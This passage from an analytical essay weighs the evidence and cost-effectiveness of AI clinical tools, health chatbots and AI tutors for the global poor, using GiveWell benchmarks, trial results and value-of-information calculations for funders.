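Suppose a clinical tool costs $1 per visit and its only benefit is to avert the deaths of young children. GiveWell assigns 116 units of value to averting a young child's death from malaria. Using that weight, and the 6x bar's limit of about $55 per unit, the tool could cost up to about $6,400 per death averted, so it would have to avert at least one death in every 6,400 visits.

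In the second Penda trial, six of the 9,691 patients died, or about one in 1,600. At that rate, 6,400 visits would include four deaths, and the tool would have to prevent one of them. The table shows how much this depends on the cost per visit:

| Cost per visit | Visits allowed per child's death averted | Share of deaths the tool must prevent, at the trial's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| $0.04 | 160,000 | 1% |
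| $0.25 | 26,000 | 6% |
| $1 | 6,400 | 25% |
| $3 | 2,100 | 76% |

The calculation treats every death as a young child's, which favors the tool because most of Penda's patients were adults. But the trial left out people who needed emergency care on arrival, and death rates are probably higher in poorer rural clinics, where a tool that worked as well could meet the bar more easily.

The $0.04 per patient that Agweyu and colleagues report covers only the language model, not the medical records system, training or coaching. They found that antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, so the tool might save money overall, though they caution that the full cost of running it could change that. If the full cost is a few cents per patient, a tool could be worth funding even if its effect is too small for any ordinary trial to detect.

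Even an effect big enough to justify $1 per visit would be hard to detect. A trial would need roughly 700,000 patients, by a standard calculation, to have a good chance of detecting a 25% fall from a death rate of one in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues considered extending their trial to look for effects on rare events such as deaths and hospital stays, but decided against it when simulations suggested they would need more than 100,000 patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed. A few such cases among thousands of visits could justify the cost, but they would hardly change the average outcome.

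The tool can also improve health without preventing deaths. At the bar, a year of healthy life may cost about $130, so a $1 visit has to add nearly three days of healthy life on average. If the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one would cost $200 and would have to save about a year and a half of healthy life. Most failures were probably much less serious, since the whole trial recorded only 27 hospital stays and six deaths. At $0.04 per visit, saving three weeks of healthy life per prevented failure would be enough.

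The Nigerian trial allows a more direct comparison, because physicians estimated how much healthy life each patient would lose if the health worker's plan replaced the physician's. On average, the AI-assisted plans saved about six days per patient. At face value, that would put a $1 tool at about 13x the benchmark, close to malaria nets. But the confidence interval runs from 35 days saved to 23 days lost, and the health workers would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician anyway. The estimate is too uncertain to support a grant, but it also gives little reason to dismiss such tools.

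### Chatbots that answer health questions

A language model can often give better answers than the people it is meant to help. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from several models with those of local clinicians, using 5,609 clinical questions collected from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. The models' answers were generally better and cost far less. They were only slightly worse when given in the local language.

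This comparison tested written answers and did not follow any patients. A community health worker still has to ask the right question, understand the reply and have the means to act on it. J-PAL's *AI for social good* describes a British experiment that used hypothetical medical cases. Language models on their own identified the condition 95% of the time. Members of the public identified it 47% of the time without a model and 35% with one. People using a model tended to leave out important details, and the models communicated poorly with them.

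The PROMPTS service in Kenya uses AI to help answer pregnant women's text messages and connects urgent cases with health professionals. In a randomized trial, women at some antenatal clinics received access to it. J-PAL reports modest improvements in the women's knowledge, birth preparation and newborn care, such as the position in which they put their babies to sleep. The women reported these changes themselves, and J-PAL's summary doesn't include an effect on deaths.

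A service for pregnant women has an advantage over a tool for general clinics because birth is dangerous. Under GiveWell's weight for a newborn's death, a program can spend about $4,700 per death averted and still meet the 6x bar. At a hypothetical cost of $1 per woman, a messaging service would need to avert one newborn death per 4,700 births. Where 20 of every 1,000 newborns die, 94 deaths would be expected among those births, so the service would have to prevent only about 1% of them. That seems possible if it gets women with warning signs to a hospital in time, but modest gains in women's knowledge don't show that it does.

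### How few trials there are

Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 randomized trials of health AI from 2018 to 2023. Vota (2026), in *Apply Now*, writes that only four of them took place in low- and middle-income countries, presumably the ones the paper's map shows in Bangladesh, Malawi, Rwanda and Viet Nam. The map also shows 26 trials in China, which the World Bank classed as a middle-income country throughout those years. Including them would bring the total to 30.

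The smaller number is still a fair guide to how little anyone had tested in the places GiveWell's charities serve. Of the 26 Chinese trials, 21 were in gastroenterology, where nearly all the trials tested software that helps specialists spot problems on video from inside the gut. Such trials provide very little evidence about how AI would perform in a rural clinic in Malawi.

Han and colleagues found that 81% of the 86 trials reported a favourable main result, but they warn that researchers may have left some failures unpublished. More than half of the trials measured how well doctors detected or diagnosed a condition, and half had fewer than 360 patients. The evidence is also mixed on whether AI lets clinicians treat more people, which Rethink Priorities considers very important. Of the 52 trials that reported on time, 18 found that AI made the work significantly faster and 13 found that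 it made the work slower. At Penda, the median consultation took 11 minutes with or without AI.

Han and colleagues stopped searching in November 2023, so their count doesn't include the recent trials of language models. The Penda and Nigerian trials have since shown that these tools can work in ordinary African clinics, that staff like them, and that notes improve, but the results also make it harder to assume that patients benefit as a result.

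Rethink Priorities saw the most potential for decision support in helping health workers in poor areas decide which patients to send to hospital, but neither trial tested this use. HEP Assist, which advises community health workers in rural Ethiopia on sick children, began a pilot through ten government call centres in 2024 but had no published results when Rethink Priorities reviewed it. J-PAL is funding a study of a tool that helps volunteer health workers detect "silent" heart attacks with a portable heart monitor. A new $60 million fund should lead to more trials of tools for health workers. The fund's first call, EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026), excludes tools that patients use directly, so evidence on chatbots for patients will have to come from elsewhere.

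## Is the enthusiasm hype, and should funders wait for randomized trials?

In early 2025 AIM recommended five ideas for new charities, none of which used AI. They included texting parents about the value of schooling and lobbying for safer recycling of lead batteries. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was surprised and asked what had deterred AIM from recommending AI projects. By the reader's count, about three-quarters of the companies at Y Combinator, a start-up incubator and roughly AIM's for-profit equivalent, were working on AI.

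The reader argued that AI advice should help poor people more than rich ones. A chatbot that is worse than a doctor may help someone who can't afford a doctor a lot, but it adds little for someone who can see one this week.

Others replied that the advice might be bad enough to do harm. A model trained mostly on text from rich countries could fail a person with limited literacy who asks about a local disease in a less common language. Making such a tool reliable and getting it to people who seldom go online would be expensive, and for subsistence farmers an ordinary website might be cheaper and easier to keep accurate. A commenter from the health organisation OneDay Health added that the poorest economies run on hand farming and basic goods, which software can do little to improve. The organisation had built a tool that uses AI-generated maps of people and roads to decide where care is most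 needed. Governments and charities showed some interest, but few had adopted it, apart from one small pilot in Pakistan.

The evidence supports the objections about delivery more than those about quality. In Rwanda, language models answered health workers' questions better than local clinicians did, and their answers were only slightly worse in the local language. But only about one in four of the poorest people in sub-Saharan Africa owns a smartphone, according to an essay by Morgan Fairless, who was AIM's director of research when it chose the five ideas. The suggestion that a website would do as well looks doubtful. Fairless cites a study of teachers in Sierra Leone by Björkegren and colleagues, who found that a chatbot on a messaging app was cheaper to use than web search and that teachers used it more.

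### Why few effective altruists work on this

Another commenter suggested that, whatever the projects' merits, few people hold the combination of views needed to start an AI charity for the global poor. A founder has to believe that global health does more good per dollar than AI safety, that AI tools will be very useful, and that better models won't make the project obsolete in a few years. People who expect the most from AI tend to work on AI itself, while those who expect little from it have no reason to build a charity around it.

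In a separate discussion, an effective altruist complained that the movement avoids uncertainty in global development by funding programmes that trials have already shown to work and doing too little to look for better ones. In this critic's view, people neglect AI projects because they defer to each other's priorities, not because anyone has looked and found nothing good.

Both explanations could be right, but neither is evidence that AI projects are cost-effective. The field also isn't neglected outside effective altruism. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting through the Noise* counts more than 450 AI applications aimed at health or education in low- and middle-income countries. Few people seem to be checking whether these applications are worth the money.

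### Earlier technology fads

Fairless thinks the development sector has been through similar enthusiasm before. In the 2010s, charities expected cheap phones to bring health services to the poorest people, and they launched so many mobile-health pilots in Uganda that the government halted new ones in 2012. Many of the tools did the same job and could not exchange data, and most of the pilots never expanded.

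Blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind Bitcoin, came next. Development agencies tried it for land registries and for refugees' identity records and payments. A 2018 review of 43 such uses found no documentation of the results their promoters had claimed. Some critics called one cash-aid pilot in Jordan a "glorified spreadsheet". Fairless suspects that the word "blockchain" helped projects attract donors, and sees "AI" doing the same now.

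The comparison with blockchain is a little unfair to AI, since randomized trials have already found that some AI tutors raise test scores. Mobile health is the closer parallel. Its pilots failed largely because health systems never adopted them, and AI tools that work could fail for the same reason. Fairless cites a survey by the Community Health Impact Coalition in which about 60% of community health worker programmes run by charities used an AI tool. Only one of 28 programmes reported that its tool was meaningfully integrated with the public health system, and two-thirds of the charities said the systems they worked in weren't ready for AI. An update covering 44 programmes found that only a few were being rigorously evaluated. It was often hard to find out even which model a tool used.

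Fairless concedes that some of the earlier enthusiasm paid off. M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone, gave many Kenyans access to financial services without a bank account. The British government put in £1 million and Vodafone matched it. Kenyans were already trading phone credit with each other, which inspired the idea and gave good evidence of demand before anyone built the product. The Center for Global Development points out that M-Pesa appeared 24 years after mobile phones first went on sale. A decade of disappointing pilots would therefore not prove that AI has nothing to offer the poor, though one famous success is weak evidence about the next project's odds.

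Even a good tool may remove only one of several obstacles. In Goldstein's podcast *Where AI Meets Development with Temina Madon and Han Sheng Chia*, Chia, who directs the Center for Global Development's work on AI, gives the example of a farmer who gets excellent advice about fertilizer but has no dealer nearby to buy it from. Madon, who runs a funder called the Agency Fund, thinks a health bot is "pretty useless" to someone who can't get care. She says conversational services for new mothers sometimes get two or three times the usual engagement, but thinks it is too early to say whether they prevent illness or death.

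### The case for waiting

Aid budgets are shrinking, so funding an untested AI tool increasingly means less money for something with better evidence. The tool may also do harm. The Center for Global Development describes a randomized trial in Nairobi that gave entrepreneurs a ChatGPT-based business adviser through WhatsApp. Profits and revenue rose for those who were already successful and fell for those who were struggling.

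It's hard to see how anyone would have learned this without a control group. Struggling businesses often do badly anyway, and their owners may have liked the advice. An average could also have hidden the harm. If a trader who makes $10 a day gains 10% and one who makes $2 a day loses 10%, together they make 80 cents a day more, and the tool would look successful in a study that reports average profit in dollars. On GiveWell's logarithmic scale, the poorer trader's loss slightly outweighs the richer one's gain, so a funder who uses the GiveWell benchmark could conclude that a tool like this does more harm than good.

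### The case against waiting

The usual complaint about randomized trials is that they are too slow. The Evidence for AI in Health fund (EVAH) allows 12 to 24 months for a full impact evaluation, so a trial that starts at the end of 2026 could run until the end of 2028, and publication would take longer. By then the tool will probably run on a different model, and the results may not apply to it. They also may not apply in another country, because people use the same tool in different ways. Fairless makes both points and concludes that not every application needs a randomized trial.

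Rich countries don't insist on a randomized trial for every AI tool, and anyone who demands one for every tool in Malawi is asking for more than American regulators do. Fairless cites a 2024 review of more than 900 medical devices with AI that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. Barely half had any study of clinical performance, and 2% had a randomized trial. The reviewers weren't happy about this, and often found too little information to judge whether a device would work in other clinics.

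Waiting also does harm if the tool is good, since people go without it in the meantime. But a funder who waits can spend the money on malaria nets, so the delay loses only the difference between the tool's benefits and the nets' benefits. Some AI funding can't be redirected this way. For example, OpenAI provided credits for an accelerator in which the Agency Fund and the Center for Global Development helped eight nonprofits add AI to their services. Those credits can't buy nets, so the alternative is worth less and waiting loses more.

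### When a trial is worth its price

The value of information is how much a study improves later funding decisions. If a funder would do the same thing whatever the study found, the study has no value to them, even if the researchers carry it out well.

A hypothetical funder could spend $10 million a year for five years on a clinical AI tool that is either excellent, at 20 times the benchmark, or nearly useless, at 1x. Money that doesn't go to the tool goes to programmes at GiveWell's 6x bar. A trial takes two years, costs $3 million (the most that EVAH pays for one evaluation), and shows for certain whether the tool is excellent or nearly useless. The table gives the gain over spending everything at 6x, measured in units of the good done by $1 million at the benchmark.

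| Chance that the tool is excellent | Fund for five years, no trial | Wait for the trial, then decide | Fund during the trial, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −203 | 3 | −78 |
| 20% | −60 | 66 | 42 |
| 50% | 225 | 192 | 282 |
| 90% | 605 | 360 | 602 |

With a 20% chance of reaching 20x, the tool averages 4.8x, less than the 6x the money would achieve elsewhere, so the funder shouldn't buy it untested. The trial creates a 20% chance that the $30 million for the last three years will achieve 20x instead of 6x. That chance is worth 0.2 × 14 × $30 million, or as much as $84 million spent at 1x. The $3 million for the trial would have produced $18 million of value elsewhere by the same measure, which leaves a gain of $66 million, equivalent under GiveWell's weights to averting about 1,700 young children's deaths from malaria.

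At a 50% chance, the tool averages 10.5x, well above the bar, and waiting for the trial's results does worse than never running the trial. It is best to start paying for the tool at once and run the trial as it spreads. This is often practical, because a programme that can't reach every clinic in its first year can choose by lottery which ones go first. The trial is barely worth its price at a 5% chance and not worth it at 90%.

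The trial's value also depends on how much money its result would redirect. With a 20% chance of success, a good result has to redirect at least $6.4 million to cover the trial's cost. A charity that will never spend more than $1 million on its chatbot shouldn't run a $3 million trial only for its own use, though the trial might still make sense if other funders would use the result.

Real trials are less reliable than this one. Suppose there is an even chance that the company changes its model so much that the funder has to decide as if there had been no trial. If the chance of success is 20%, the gain from waiting falls from 66 to 24. If it is 50%, funding during the trial comes to about 245, still more than the 225 without a trial. So the speed of AI progress weakens the case for trials, but doesn't overturn it in this example.

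A more serious problem is that $3 million may not be enough for a conclusive trial. Detecting a 25% fall in deaths at clinics like Penda's requires 700,000 patients, which leaves about $4 for each. If funders can't distinguish a 20x tool from a 1x tool with a trial they can afford, they have to rely on indirect evidence or decline to fund the tool.

### Cheaper tests first

Most people in this dispute favour something between scaling up without evidence and waiting for a large trial. Fairless suggests measuring intermediate outcomes and running A/B tests, in which a charity shows two versions of its tool to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. An A/B test can take only days, and the charity can repeat it whenever the model changes. But it doesn't show whether either version is better than having no tool. If the makers of the Nairobi business adviser had compared two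 versions, they could have picked the better one and still not known that it was hurting struggling firms.

Improving an intermediate outcome may not improve the final one. At Penda, doctors preferred the notes that clinicians wrote with AI, but the trial of patient outcomes didn't establish a benefit. It seems sensible to use large trials and A/B tests together. A large trial can establish once that a quick measure, such as the share of sick children whom health workers correctly refer to hospital, is associated with better health. A/B tests can then check that a new model hasn't made that measure worse.

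EVAH funds studies in stages. Validation studies must already have shown that a tool is accurate. For tools that are new to clinics, EVAH offers up to $1 million over 3 to 12 months to study whether health workers use them, whether they are safe and how they fit into the working day. For mature tools, it offers up to $3 million to study their effects on health and the health system.

A first stage saves money only if it stops enough weak projects. At these maximum prices, sending ten tools straight to a full evaluation costs $30 million. Giving all ten the $1 million study first, then fully evaluating only the five that pass, costs $25 million. If fewer than a third drop out, staging costs more money than it saves. A third is a low threshold when so many tools fail simply because people don't use them, and checking usage can cost far less than $1 million.

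### Which bets are safest?

How much testing a project needs also depends on what funders already know about it. The Center for Global Development sorts AI projects into three kinds of bet. The safest is to add AI to a programme that already works, to deliver it more cheaply or to more people. For example, trials have shown that one-to-one arithmetic tutoring helps children, but there aren't enough tutors. The funder then only has to check whether AI preserves what made the programme work.

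A riskier bet is to use AI on a known but unsolved problem, such as finding new vaccines or reducing corruption, where existing programmes work in some places but not others. The riskiest is to look for uses that nobody has thought of. A funder can't specify these in advance, so it has to back people instead, for example by placing entrepreneurs in clinics and schools to see what they come up with. The Center for Global Development thinks that returns may rise with risk but admits that nobody will know until funders try.

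The two categories are hard to separate. Advice to farmers appears in the first as a proven programme and in the second as one with inconsistent results. Adding AI to a proven programme can also remove the part that made it work. For example, the Hindi reading app replaces a teacher with a phone, so it is a safe bet only if the teacher wasn't essential.

Madon disagrees with the approach more fundamentally. She told Goldstein that she would rather see products built for people than AI added to programmes. She would start with a teacher who has 70 pupils at different levels and ask what would make her day easier. This is closer to how M-Pesa began, and it would probably lead to fewer tools that nobody opens. But a product teachers love may do nothing for their pupils, and a donor would have no earlier trial of the programme to rely on.

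### What funders are doing

The largest sum for testing is the $60 million that Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation said they would spend through EVAH over three years (Wellcome, *EVAH*). The full amount would pay for 20 full evaluations at the maximum price, but the fund also supports studies of cost and of whether patients and health workers accept the tools. Under the first call, at least 80% of each grant must go to organisations in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia.

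EVAH won't pay for software development, or for any rollout beyond what an evaluation needs, so its trials will be worth their cost only if someone else acts on the results, most likely a health ministry or another donor. This has some precedent in education. An expert panel backed by the World Bank and the British government recommended a short list of teaching methods in 2020 and 2023, and Fairless reports that both institutions' project documents have mentioned the two main methods much more often in recent years. He proposes a similar panel for AI, with staff who keep a public review of the evidence up to date. He expects it might recommend dull things like connectivity and staff training. The economist Lant Pritchett has long objected to such lists. He thinks policies usually fail because of the incentives of the people who run the system, not because those people lack a list of what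 works. If he is right, a good trial result will change less than assumed in the arithmetic above.

Coefficient Giving plans to keep funding projects that deploy AI in health, education or agriculture through its regular grantmaking. It therefore excluded them from *Coefficient Giving RFP* (Mousa, 2026), which offered grants of up to $10 million to prepare global health work for a world that AI has transformed. In regular grantmaking, an AI tutor or clinical tool presumably has to compete on equal terms with every other way of helping the same people.

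AIM still hasn't recommended an AI charity, at least among the first four ideas for its September 2026 programme. AIM's *Introducing our newest recommended ideas* lists mobile contraception clinics, pain relief for the seriously ill, taxes on sugary drinks, and a digital self-help course for depression. The course comes closest to an AI charity, though AIM's summary doesn't mention AI. It follows a World Health Organization programme in which people work through the material themselves with a little human guidance. If a founder later used a language model to provide some of that guidance, it would be the safest kind of bet, provided that patients didn't need the guidance to come from a human.
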